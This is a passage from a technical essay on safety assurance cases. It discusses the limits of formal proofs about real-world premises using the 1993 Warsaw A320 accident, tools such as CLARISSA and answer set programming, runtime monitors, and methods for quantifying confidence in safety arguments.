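The group spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, also had no shim bugs. Its developers had proved, for example, that every message fits into a UDP packet, while Verdi crashed on messages that were too large. So verification works where it applies, and extending it to more of the system is worthwhile. But the study covers only three systems, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

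More recent work on production systems supports the same conclusion, although engineers specified these systems formally without proving the code correct. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that gaps between formal models and code are common, based on specifications from projects including MongoDB and etcd. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, a step that the protocol treats as indivisible is really several concurrent operations, so a model of the protocol alone cannot reveal bugs that depend on their order. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that software is only as solid as its implementers' assumptions, even when it starts from a formal specification. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also says that there would be many more bugs without the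 specification. Unlike Fonseca and colleagues, neither source counts bugs in verified code.

The false assumptions in the 2017 study were mostly about other software, which has source code and usually a manual. Developers could have looked up how UDP behaves. Facts about runways, drivers and hospital wards are harder to write down, for several reasons.

### Lists of hazards and causes

A model checker can examine every state of a model because the model defines its states. There is no such definition of everything that can go wrong with an aircraft, so a list of hazards, like H1, H2 and H3 in the control-system example, has to enter a proof as a premise.

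Rushby suspects that it will be much harder to justify the completeness of our knowledge than its accuracy. One reason is that engineers can test a written statement, such as a claim that an aircraft stops within 1,500 metres, but a hazard that nobody has written down gives them nothing to test.

The Warsaw investigation shows how easily people leave out relevant facts. Höhl and Ladkin drew a graph of every event and condition mentioned in the official report, and asked of each pair whether the second would still have happened without the first. The embankment counts as a cause under this test. The collision with it killed one of the pilots and left a passenger unconscious in a cabin filling with smoke. The report describes all this and lists the embankment among its findings, but its statement of causes omits both the embankment and the condition of the runway surface. The report's only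 recommendation about the embankment is that the Polish authorities should describe it in their guide for pilots.

These investigators knew which accident they were explaining, and they had the wreckage and the flight recorders. A team listing the hazards of a new design has to anticipate accidents that haven't happened.

### The qualification problem

Even a rule that everybody accepts has exceptions, and there is no obvious end to them. A landed aircraft compresses its shock absorbers or spins its wheels, unless it is moving too fast on a flooded runway. The rule might also fail if the runway is icy, a sensor has broken, a wheel bearing has seized or a mechanic has left a locking pin in place. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem.

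Ladkin illustrates the difficulty with a pedestrian who steps out three metres in front of a bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. The laws of physics don't strictly imply that the bus will hit the pedestrian, because they allow all the atoms in the bus to jump backwards at the same moment. This is so unlikely that no safety case needs to consider it, but it shows that when we say one event causes another, we mean something like "inevitable provided that nothing unusual intervenes", and logic has no ready-made symbol for "unusual".

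An engineer could invent one:

```
landed AND NOT unusual  IMPLIES  (compressed OR spinning)
```

If "unusual" means anything that would make the rule fail, the axiom is true by definition. But to use it, the engineer has to show that nothing unusual will happen on any landing, which is as hard as showing that the rule never fails. If "unusual" stands for a fixed list, such as flooding, ice and broken sensors, people can check each item, but the list may be incomplete.

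Classical logic makes this worse because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If K and S entail R, then K, S and "the runway is flooded" also entail R. An engineer who hears about the flood will start to doubt K, but the solver will still derive that the spoilers extend. If someone then enters flight recorder data showing that the aircraft had landed with neither signal present, the premises contradict each other and the solver can derive anything. Logics that allow exceptions can withdraw conclusions, but somebody still has to specify the exceptions.

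### Symbols, unstated expertise and relevance

A formal text can define some symbols in terms of others, but its most basic symbols need an informal description of what they refer to in the environment. Zave and Jackson call this description a designation. Van Lamsweerde considers designations essential and says that people often neglect them. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, likewise stresses that every term should relate to the environment, but a checker cannot enforce this.

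Whether K was false at Warsaw depends on the designation of "landed". If the word means running on at least one main gear, K was false for nine seconds.

If "landed" means instead that both shock absorbers are compressed, K is always true, and R requires only that the spoilers extend once the shock absorbers are compressed, which they did even at Warsaw. The proof succeeds on either reading, but only the first gives a requirement that would have helped the passengers.

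A prose specification can be unclear even when the machine already exists. The official report says in one place that the wheel brakes don't depend on the 72-knot condition, and in another that they began to work only when the wheels reached the equivalent of 72 knots. Leyman states the rule for the spoilers differently from the report. In his version, one main wheel on the ground is enough if it turns fast enough. Ladkin found ambiguities and gaps in the flight crew manual's description of the brakes when he translated it into a formal notation.

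Another obstacle is that experts don't state everything they know. An A320 with its flaps fully extended gets strong extra lift close to the ground, as all low-winged airliners do. An aerodynamics specialist would hardly think to mention this, but whoever writes the rule for the shock absorbers needs to know it. Ladkin reports that Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, thought most software engineers had neither the information nor the training to deal with such problems. Similarly, in Chapar, a standard function for sending data could keep part of a failed message and attach it to the next one, and the function's documentation did not mention this.

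It is also hard to know in advance which facts are relevant. Jackson suggested limiting the description of the environment to the subject matter of the problem, which for a handbrake would seem to exclude the air conditioning. But van Lamsweerde points out that a car's engine speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A driver waiting on a hill with the engine running could therefore release the handbrake by turning on the air conditioning. K, S ⊢ R still holds. The fault is in R, where a faster engine counts as a sign that the driver wants to leave.

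A fact that matters little to the safety of one system can be critical to another. In January 1995, an X-31 research aircraft crashed in California because ice had blocked the unheated tube that measures airspeed. Ladkin notes that such icing is ordinary even in small aircraft like his own Piper Archer. The Archer would not have crashed, because it has no flight-control computer that depends on the reading. An engineer who reused the Archer's list of relevant facts for the X-31 would have had no reason to give ice much weight.

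### Facts that change

A true premise can become false after the proof is finished. For example, deep tyre grooves clear water from under the wheels, but they wear down with every landing. The A320 at Warsaw was officially serviceable and its documents were valid, yet its tyres were worn enough to make aquaplaning more likely.

Other facts change within minutes. The control tower told the crew that the wind was from 160 degrees at 25 kilometres per hour, which would have been partly a headwind. A weather front was crossing the airport, and over 18 minutes the wind turned to 270 degrees. The aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots. The recorded airport information included a forecast of no significant change.

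People also change systems on purpose. Leyman understood from informal contacts that after the accident Lufthansa recommended using less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus added logic to reduce lift at touchdown. The first change alters K and the second alters S, so either would require rechecking an old proof about the spoilers. A proof assistant can rerun the proof when someone edits an axiom, but it doesn't detect physical changes in the aircraft, such as a worn tyre.

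### How a deductive step relocates the induction

Engineers learn most of K from experience, and experience is always limited. Suppose test pilots have landed an aircraft 500 times, and on every landing the shock absorbers or the wheels gave the right signal. The step from these tests to all future landings is inductive:

- P: The signals worked on all 500 test landings.
- C: The signals will work on every landing.

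A prover rejects this, so the engineer adds a premise:

- Q: If the signals worked on all 500 test landings, they will work on every landing.

The argument is now deductive and the prover accepts it, but Q is just "P implies C". If P is true, Q is true exactly when C is true. Someone who was 90% sure of C after seeing the tests should therefore be 90% sure of Q, and no surer of C than before. This is what Graydon means by relocating the induction.

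A more informative premise would be that the tests covered every condition that affects the signals. A reviewer could then ask whether any of the 500 landings took place on a flooded runway with a tailwind. But as with a list of hazards, the tests cannot show that the engineers thought of every condition.

### Can logic describe the world?

Rushby argues that people should represent their knowledge in logic wherever they can. Software is already logic, so there is no obstacle in principle to formalizing its requirements and code. The world of devices, people and institutions looks less promising, but Rushby sees signs that logic can describe it too. Developers already build computer models of machines, of people operating them, and of whole organizations for purposes such as disaster planning. These simulations are themselves software, so it should be possible, with difficulty, to represent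 them in a logical framework. (For safety cases Rushby prefers simpler constraints, such as a maximum stopping distance.)

Foster and colleagues hold that nobody can fully formalize an assurance case, because people validate its models informally. One could formalize the validation too, perhaps with axioms about test landings and the instruments that recorded them, but one would then have to establish that the instruments worked and that the axioms described them correctly.

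The two positions are compatible because Rushby is concerned with writing knowledge down, and Foster and colleagues with finding out whether it is true. For the spoilers, K took one line to write, but logic could not have shown that it was true. Rushby himself does not expect to reduce safety claims to self-evident axioms, and he calls his proposals speculative. Foster and colleagues are therefore right that some of the work will always be informal, but that doesn't settle how much of K is worth formalizing.

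Warsaw suggests that more detail can be worth the trouble. Instead of assuming K, an engineer could try to derive it from the load on the wheels, using figures like Leyman's:

| Airspeed (knots) | Lift (tonnes) | Load on wheels (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 51.5 | 7.3 |
| 149 | 49.5 | 9.3 |
| 143 | 45.6 | 13.2 |
| 136 | 41.2 | 17.6 |

The new axiom would be that both shock absorbers are compressed if the load is at least 12.6 tonnes. A solver asked to prove that every landing compresses them would instead return a counterexample, such as a landing at 149 knots. The engineer would then have to rely on the wheels and explain why they would always spin. This could have drawn attention to the problem before anyone flew the aircraft in a storm.

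But the new axiom also has an exception, because it assumes the two main gears share the load equally. Leyman estimates that the delay at Warsaw would have been about four seconds if the wings had been level. It was nine because the pilot had banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind and landed on one side.

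## Methods for encoding background knowledge

An engineer who replaces a one-line axiom about landings with figures for lift and load still has to choose how to encode that knowledge. Researchers have proposed numerical bounds, rules with exceptions, ready-made argument fragments, and monitors that check an assumption while the system runs.

### Bounds in place of simulations

Car makers often have a computer simulation of their brakes, with equations that give the exact deceleration in given circumstances. Rushby thinks such models contain both too much and too little for a safety case. The case has no use for the exact deceleration at every moment. It may need the maximum stopping distance, but the simulation gives that only indirectly, since someone would have to run it under every combination of conditions. Rushby therefore proposes recording knowledge as constraints, for example:

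```
dry(road) AND speed ≤ 50 km/h  IMPLIES  stopping_distance ≤ 20 m
```

Engineers can test a 20-metre bound on a car's stopping distance by braking hard on many dry roads and checking whether the car ever needs more. To confirm a simulation of the braking, they would have to check all its equations, including those for tyre grip and brake temperature. The bound also leaves some room for error, so it can be true even if the simulation's equations are slightly wrong.

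An engineer who runs a simulation may notice the car behaving strangely, but engineers used to have no way to run a list of constraints. An SMT solver can now search for values that satisfy all of them, which gives the engineer a concrete example of what the constraints allow.

Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, tried this on a known problem with Airbus autopilots. On the A320 and some other models, the autopilot responded to excessive speed during a descent by changing mode. If the aircraft was below the altitude that the crew had entered in case they had to abort the landing, the new mode was a climb at maximum thrust. On 24 September 1994, the crew of a Tarom A310 bound for Paris Orly faced an unexpected mode change of this kind, and their reaction made the aircraft pitch up violently and stall.

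A realistic flight model needs differential equations, and programs that search such models exhaustively can rarely handle more than five continuous variables. Bass and colleagues replaced the equations with crude relations, such as "altitude increases while the pitch is positive". They then used a model checker built on an SMT solver to check whether the aircraft could climb strongly while the pilots intended to descend.

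The solver found a scenario in a fraction of a second, but it was absurd. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401, just over the limit of 400, and later fell to zero while the aircraft kept climbing. No constraint ruled this out. The group added a rule that airspeed changes by at most 10 per step, and tied altitude more closely to pitch. In the next scenario, the pilots begin to descend at an airspeed of about 200 and extend the flaps. The limit with flaps extended is 180, so the autopilot changes mode and the aircraft climbs. This was the known problem, which Airbus has since corrected. A surprise in such a crude model may come from its approximations, so in the group's method, analysts then try to reproduce the scenario in a detailed simulator.

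A constraint that is too loose wastes some time by producing absurd scenarios that a person has to dismiss, but one that is too strict is more dangerous because it removes real situations from the search without warning. The rule about pitch is too strict if "pitch" means the angle of the nose, because it excludes airliners, which normally descend to the runway with the nose slightly raised, and stalled aircraft, which can fall with the nose up. This doesn't undermine the scenario that the group found, but if the solver had found nothing, the result would not have covered those flights.

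Solvers can also reveal which assumptions an argument needs. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), Rushby modelled two controllers that calculate the same command from the same sensor data, and a checker that reports a fault if their outputs differ. The claim is that the output is correct whenever the checker reports no fault. Each counterexample led Rushby to add an assumption:

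- Both controllers fail and produce the same wrong output. Rushby assumes that two faulty controllers never agree.
- The component that distributes the sensor data sends different data to each controller, but errors make their outputs match. Rushby assumes that different inputs lead to different outputs.
- The distributor sends the same wrong data to both. Rushby assumes that if both controllers receive the same data, the data are correct.

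The proof succeeds with all three assumptions and fails if any one is removed. But the solver produced the last two counterexamples only after Rushby added the distributor to the model. Before that, both controllers automatically received perfect data. Rushby added it because he knew that a weak voltage can make two receivers read the same signal differently. He also knew that a shared power supply can cause errors in both controllers, but he left power supplies out of the model, so no counterexample could involve one.

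### Rules with exceptions

Engineers often know a rule that usually holds and some of its exceptions. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, can represent this directly. Here is a simplified axiom about the A320's spoilers, with ":-" meaning "if":

```
signals_work :- landed, not flooded.
landed.
flooded.
```

Given only the first two lines, the program concludes that the signals work. It can't prove "flooded", so it treats "not flooded" as true, a rule called negation as failure. Adding the third line lets the program prove "flooded", so it withdraws its conclusion, which a solver for classical logic would not do.

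The drawback of writing "not flooded" in the rule is that the program treats an uninspected runway like a dry one. The engineer can avoid this with classical negation, by writing "-flooded" instead, which requires a positive statement that the runway is not flooded. This is usually the better choice for a hazard, because the developer bears the burden of proof. However, the engineer then has to supply such a statement for every exception, and the list of exceptions may be endless.

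Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas used answer set programming in CLARISSA, a set of tools for Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby write in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, that they developed the method partly because they had seen existing assurance cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that Assurance 2.0 requires people to assess whether an argument is sound before they attach probabilities to it.

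Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe how CLARISSA represents claims. An engineer, sometimes with help from a language model, reduces each statement to an object, a property and an environment. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes:

- object: arducopter_software
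- property: fit_for_purpose
- environment: arducopterEnv

The group built a case that ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, can carry out surveillance flights safely and securely. When a claim has several objects, the engineer also tells the program how the properties apply to them. For example, calling two requirements documents "consistent" could mean that they agree with each other or that each is free of contradictions.

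CLARISSA then translates the whole case, turning evidence into facts, argument steps into rules, and the top claim into a query. For example, the software is fit for purpose if it has three "overarching properties" (intent, correctness and innocuity) and a side claim about using these properties to show compliance also holds. A reasoner called s(CASP) works backwards from the query and displays its justification as a tree. If it cannot prove the claim, the engineer can query the claim's negation to see why.

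Defeaters become part of the rules. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, give most argument steps this form:

```
parent_claim :- subclaims, side_claims, -defeater.
```

Each claim can be true, false or unsupported. A parent claim can be true if it has no defeater (a recorded doubt) or if its defeater has been refuted. It is unsupported while the defeater is unresolved. It is also unsupported if the defeater turns out to be true, because a flaw in a safety argument does not show that the system is unsafe. A second rule makes the claim false only if the true defeater is "exact", meaning that it directly contradicts the claim.

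A reviewer's doubt therefore blocks the claim until somebody deals with it. CLARISSA can also identify some defeaters automatically, by using negation as failure to draw conclusions from what the case leaves out, but a doubt that neither people nor the tools raise has no effect on the claim.

### What CLARISSA checks

The main checks on the ArduCopter case were these:

| Check | Question | Example |
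|---|---|---|
| Defeaters | Does the top claim follow, with no unresolved defeaters? | If not, s(CASP) lists the defeaters |
| Consistency | Does any object have properties that exclude each other? | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | Does a claim have every kind of support it needs? | A claim about testing needs evidence that the tests passed, covered the requirements and covered the code's structure |
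| Completeness | Do all objects of a certain type have a given property? | Every assessment of the ArduCopter must be complete |

The consistency check addresses a weakness of Isabelle/SACM, which doesn't detect contradictions between claims written in English. CLARISSA can report such a conflict if someone has written a rule that makes the two properties mutually exclusive. Experts wrote the consistency and adequacy rules by hand. Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that adequacy rules require a deeper understanding of the domain, but point out that a team can reuse them on every later version of a large case.

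The completeness rule looks for an assessment X that satisfies "assessment(X), not process_complete(X)". In the ArduCopter example, it found the security assessment, which lacked the property "process_complete". Negation as failure is cautious here because an assessment counts as incomplete until the case states otherwise. It was unsafe with "not flooded" because the absence of information about flooding counted as the absence of flooding. An engineer who uses negation as failure has to consider whether missing information would lead to a safe or an unsafe conclusion.

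The check covers only the objects that the writer of the case listed in advance. If nobody listed an assessment of the drone's battery, s(CASP) cannot flag that assessment as incomplete. Completeness in this sense is much weaker than having identified every hazard.

Murugesan and colleagues introduce their work with a small argument by Holloway that shows how much depends on the rules. Jon's father must decide whether Tim, a college student, is a safe enough driver to take Jon to a football game. The case has three possible flaws: a testimonial mentions a minor accident despite the claim that Tim has had none, Tim's licence comes from a different state, and the case contains nothing about the condition of the car.

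CLARISSA could detect the contradiction if someone entered the accident as a property instead of leaving it in the testimonial. It could detect the licence problem if the environment fields named the two states and a rule compared them. It could detect the missing car if an adequacy rule required a roadworthy one, but whoever writes that rule has already thought of the car, so the rule would mainly help the next parent.

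The group reports positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases in avionics and nuclear power. A count of errors that reviewers missed and the tools found would be stronger evidence. SRI's project page for *Assurance 2.0* lists the tools as available from Adelard, so they are beyond the prototype stage.

A shared ontology might make the completeness check less dependent on the author. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. If drone makers maintained one together, a program could compare each safety case with a list that its author had not written. As a step in this direction, Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, envision the AdvoCATE toolset adding information from domain ontologies to the nodes of an argument. These ontologies would be written in OWL, a standard ontology language. Denney,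 Pai and their colleagues have used AdvoCATE in real projects with unmanned aircraft, which shows that the toolset is usable but not that the ontologies improved the safety cases. Varadarajan and colleagues list an ontology for assurance cases as future work.

### Argument fragments approved in advance

An experienced practitioner told Rushby that regulators without a strong safety culture might accept almost any safety case after probing a few minor details. Standards have an advantage because many experts debate them before anyone applies them. Rushby suggested that communities could review common tactics of argument in the same way, so that a custom-built case would depend less on the few people who review it.

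Assurance 2.0 encodes background knowledge in "theories", which are reusable fragments of argument that come with their own justification. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues compare a theory to a function in a computer program, which programmers define once and call whenever they need it. Experts can examine a theory separately and approve it in advance. An engineer who applies it to a system has to satisfy its preconditions, supply the evidence it calls for, and either refute each defeater it lists or justify accepting the remaining risk.

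One example is a theory about modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. For the decision "compressed or spinning", the tests must show that each signal can change the outcome by itself. The theory applies once engineers have completed a set of tests based on the requirements. If those tests also achieve full coverage, the safety case can use this to support a claim that the code contains no unintended functions, because the tests would probably not exercise code that serves no requirement.

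This inference is open to doubt. For example, a line that divides by y − 37 contains no decision, so the tests can reach full coverage without ever setting y to 37, where the division fails. Every engineer who uses the theory has to answer this defeater if the theory lists it, but if the experts overlooked it, every safety case that uses the theory has the same gap.

Engineers must also justify why a theory fits a particular system, and nobody can approve that justification in advance. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) make this justification the main purpose of the argument. They work at DNV, a Norwegian certification company, and report that industrial safety cases easily become cluttered with descriptions of methods and working procedures. They recommend that engineers cite an established method, explain why it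 suits the circumstances, and use its results as evidence, without arguing for the method itself.

For systems with many parts, McGeorge and Glomsrud add contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Suppose a controller works correctly if its supply is between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, and the power unit guarantees between 4.9 and 5.1. The guarantee implies the assumption, so the power unit meets the controller's needs. Different experts can argue for each component without knowing the details of the other. If the manufacturer changes the power unit, engineers can keep the argument for the controller and check only the new unit and whether its guarantee still implies the assumption.

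Contracts turn some background knowledge into guarantees that someone is responsible for meeting. For example, the maker of the spoilers can require a guarantee from the maker of the wheel sensors. But some assumptions at the system's boundary, such as those about the weather, have no component to guarantee them.

Theories can also conflict even if each is correct. Suppose one theory justifies relying on a pair of controllers because their faults are independent, and another justifies verifying a program once and installing it in both. A safety case that uses both theories wrongly assumes independent faults, because the controllers share any faults in the program.

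CLARISSA checks for such conflicts with rules that list incompatible combinations. In the ArduCopter case, one rule covered the combination of requirements testing to design assurance level C and code coverage to level A, the strictest level in aviation. But somebody has to foresee each conflict to write a rule for it. A library of 50 theories contains 1,225 pairs, and some conflicts may involve three theories.

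### Watching assumptions after approval

A premise can also become false after everyone has approved it. Varadarajan and colleagues show how tools could catch some of these changes during development. They emulated a software update that added log4j, a logging library with a known security vulnerability. A tool that tracks how results depend on files reran the security analysis, and the analysis reported a violation. CLARISSA then generated a defeater and attached it to the affected claim.

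This works because the change was in a file and somebody had already discovered the vulnerability. A worn tyre or a change in the wind doesn't alter any file, so to detect it a system needs a runtime monitor, a program that checks an assumption against live measurements and raises an alarm or changes the system's behaviour when they don't match. Rushby pointed out in 2010 that once engineers have formalized an assumption, software can build the monitor automatically.

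A program monitoring the assumption that failed at Warsaw would have to recognize that the aircraft had landed while its shock absorbers were uncompressed and its wheels were not spinning. It would need a way to detect the landing that did not depend on the shock absorbers or wheels, and if engineers had had a reliable one, they could have used it to control the spoilers. The alarm would also come after touchdown, when little runway might be left.

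Monitoring the conditions under which the assumption holds would have been more useful. After the accident at Warsaw, Leyman calculated the highest speed at which the braking logic works, and the crew had come in faster than that. A monitor with that limit could have warned them to abort the landing, but someone would have had to work out the limit beforehand.

The three assumptions about the pair of controllers are not equally easy to monitor. A monitor can check directly whether different inputs have led to different outputs. It can't check that two faulty controllers never agree, because a real system has no signal that shows whether a controller is faulty. Rushby's model includes such a signal, but only for the analysis. To confirm that the sensor data are correct, the monitor needs an independent source of the same data.

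An alarm can also do harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were recovering from a major upset in an Airbus A300. The aircraft's systems measured a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated the reading as implausible, and reset a data connection. The reading was correct, and the reset left the pilots without their instruments at a critical moment. A monitor detects only that a measurement and an assumption disagree, so engineers have to decide in advance which to trust.

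Rushby cites this incident in a proposal to use monitors on damaged aircraft. If an assumption behind the normal controls fails, a monitor derived from the safety case would switch the aircraft to adaptive controls, which change their behaviour in flight. A regulator might accept these less predictable controls on an aircraft that would otherwise be lost, but would worry a great deal about the monitor switching to them on a healthy one. The monitor therefore needs an unusually good safety case of its own.

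### Cost, coverage and responsibility

Nobody appears to have compared these methods experimentally, so the costs in the table are judgements based on the work each one requires.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Who must vouch for the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint models | Low for each bound, plus time to sort out absurd scenarios | Quantities and components in the model | Specialists in the physical system |
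| Rules with exceptions | Structured fields for every claim, plus handwritten rules | Conflicts and gaps that someone has written a rule for | Domain experts and the author of the case |
| Theories | High at first, low for each reuse | Established methods, such as testing and hazard analysis | Expert reviewers for the theory, and the author for its fit |
| Runtime monitors | Sensors, and a safe response to each alarm | Assumptions about things the system can measure | Engineers who choose the limits, sensors and responses |

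Bounds and monitors work well together for physical quantities. Engineers can test a bound on stopping distance before approval, and a monitor can keep comparing it with the real distance as the brakes wear. An adequacy rule is harder to test because no simple experiment can establish, for example, that three kinds of evidence are enough to support a claim about testing. The rule therefore depends on the judgement of the people who wrote it, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

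None of the four methods finds a hazard that nobody has thought of, but theories let one team learn from a hazard that another team missed. After the Warsaw accident, experts could have added a fast landing on a flooded runway to the defeaters of a theory about detecting touchdown. Every later team that applied the theory would then have had to explain why its own aircraft could stop in those conditions.

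## Uncertain premises and confidence in the conclusion

An expert may be only 99% sure that the stopping distance is at most 20 metres. In PVS, the bound is either an axiom or not, so the proof does not include the remaining 1% of doubt. A valid proof guarantees a true conclusion if its axioms are true, but if each axiom is only very likely, the small doubts can add up and leave the conclusion uncertain.

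### Fifty premises at 99%

Suppose a valid argument has n premises, and premise i is true with probability pᵢ. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, so

```
P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]
```

With fifty premises, each held with 99% confidence, the doubts add up to 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the proof guarantees only 50% confidence in the conclusion. To guarantee 99%, the doubt about each premise would have to average one in 5,000. With a hundred premises at 99%, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

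The 50% figure is a worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, the probability that all fifty are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. If they are always true together or false together, it is 99%. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a system may be safe even if its fault tree is wrong, so a low guaranteed probability is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

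These percentages measure belief in a claim, not how often something fails. In Holloway's example, the limit of one in a million per year is part of the claim about H2, and a reviewer might be 95% sure that the claim is true. Diemert and Weber (2025) warn in *Certus* that non-experts may misread 93% confidence as a 7% chance of system failure.

### Shared causes

Premises in a safety case are rarely independent. Engineers often derive a program from the same specification as its test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) model this with invented numbers in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. In their example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the program has a 1% chance of being wrong and the oracle has a 5% chance. If it isn't, these chances rise to 50% and 98%.

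Overall, the program is wrong with probability 1.5% and the oracle with probability 5.9%. In the model, both are wrong in one case in 185, because one bad specification can make both wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen a sixth as often, in about one case in 1,100.

The effect of a shared cause depends on the argument. If a conclusion needs fifty premises to be true, a shared cause makes them fail together, so the chance that none fails is higher and the 60.5% estimate would be too low. But if a case relies on tests to catch mistakes in a program, a shared cause weakens the case, because the tests are least reliable when the program is most likely to be wrong.

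The same problem affects backup systems. A reactor may have two programs, called channels, that can each shut it down. Rushby points out in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that some demands, or situations requiring a shutdown, are harder for both channels even if separate teams write them. Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on one hard demand in 100 and on no easy ones. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one failure of both channels in a million demands, but the true figure is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, even if their failures on hard demands are unrelated. The difference is the covariance between the two channels' failure probabilities across demands, which is hard to estimate.

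### Software that may be perfect

Engineers could measure the failure rate of the whole system by testing it. If a program fails on a proportion p of demands, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with 99% confidence therefore takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. At one test a minute, that is 32 days, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take nearly nine years. The tests must also occur with the same probabilities as demands in real operation, and something has to judge every result correctly. For these reasons, Rushby puts the practical limit of such testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands.

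Littlewood suggested a way past this limit, and Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked it out for two channels in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Channel A is an ordinary program that presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, defines perfect software as software that will never fail, however long it operates.

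Suppose A fails on one demand in 10,000, which testing can show, and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Then:

```
P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
                         = 1/10,000 × 1/100
                         = 1/1,000,000
```

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. We can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once we know A's failure rate, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes the product as an upper bound. It is one because it allows for the possibility that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

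The rule requires that either channel can make the system safe without the other, and that we know both numbers. The second condition is harder to meet. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd)*, note that an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers will not be independent. An assessor might think that the company's work on both channels was either superb, making both numbers practically zero, or poor, making both twice as high as above. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the averages are still one in 10,000 and 1%, but the bound doubles to two in a million.

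The 1% is also a judgement, and it has to cover errors in the specification, false assumptions about the environment and faults in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs of all three kinds in verified software. Rushby expects the chance of imperfection to be smaller when a machine has checked the verification, which gives formal proof a numerical role in a safety case. Unlike A's failure rate, however, that chance can't be measured by running the program.

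### Three ways to calculate confidence

Two channels are a simple case. For a whole safety argument, researchers have proposed calculating confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. Most proposals use Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory or subjective logic.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts depend on which. In the software example, arrows lead from the specification to the program and the oracle, and from those two to the test results. The analyst gives each fact a table of probabilities, with an entry for each combination of values of the facts it depends on. A computer then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate, for example, how likely the program is to be correct after it has passed its tests.

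A program cannot derive such a network from the safety argument, because the argument doesn't record which premises share a cause, so someone has to add that knowledge. The calculations are also hard to check by eye. Bloomfield and Rushby report that requiring a testable specification cuts the chance of an incorrect program passing its tests from 33% to 13%. The inputs they print give a smaller reduction, from 14% to 8%. The software would produce their reported figures if it used 86%, instead of the printed 30%, for the chance that an incorrect program passes when the oracle is also bad.

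Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from lack of evidence. An analyst might assign 0.7 to "the fault tree is sufficient", 0.1 to "it is insufficient" and leave 0.2 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. In ordinary probability the analyst would have to divide the 0.2 between the two statements.

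Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, treats the same three numbers (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) as an opinion. Because the numbers add up to one, an opinion can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Subjective logic has its own rules for combining opinions, and an opinion can be translated into a probability distribution.

### One bad hazard among twenty-one

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. For each proposal, they tried to reproduce the published example and then changed it to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. The other three had no worked example they could test this way.

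One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. The safety argument covers 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, formal verification supports the claim that the developers have eliminated the hazard, and the analyst rates this evidence 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain.

For the last hazard there are two pieces of evidence, a fault tree rated 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and test results rated 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The method combines them as follows:

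- Both are sufficient: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- One is sufficient and the other uncertain: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.31.
- They conflict, one being sufficient and the other insufficient: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19.

The method discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a sufficiency of (0.35 + 0.31) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.815. It then averages over all 21 hazards with equal weights, and the top claim gets 0.801.

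Now the formal verification of one hazard turns out badly, and the analyst changes its rating to 0.05 sufficient and 0.9 insufficient:

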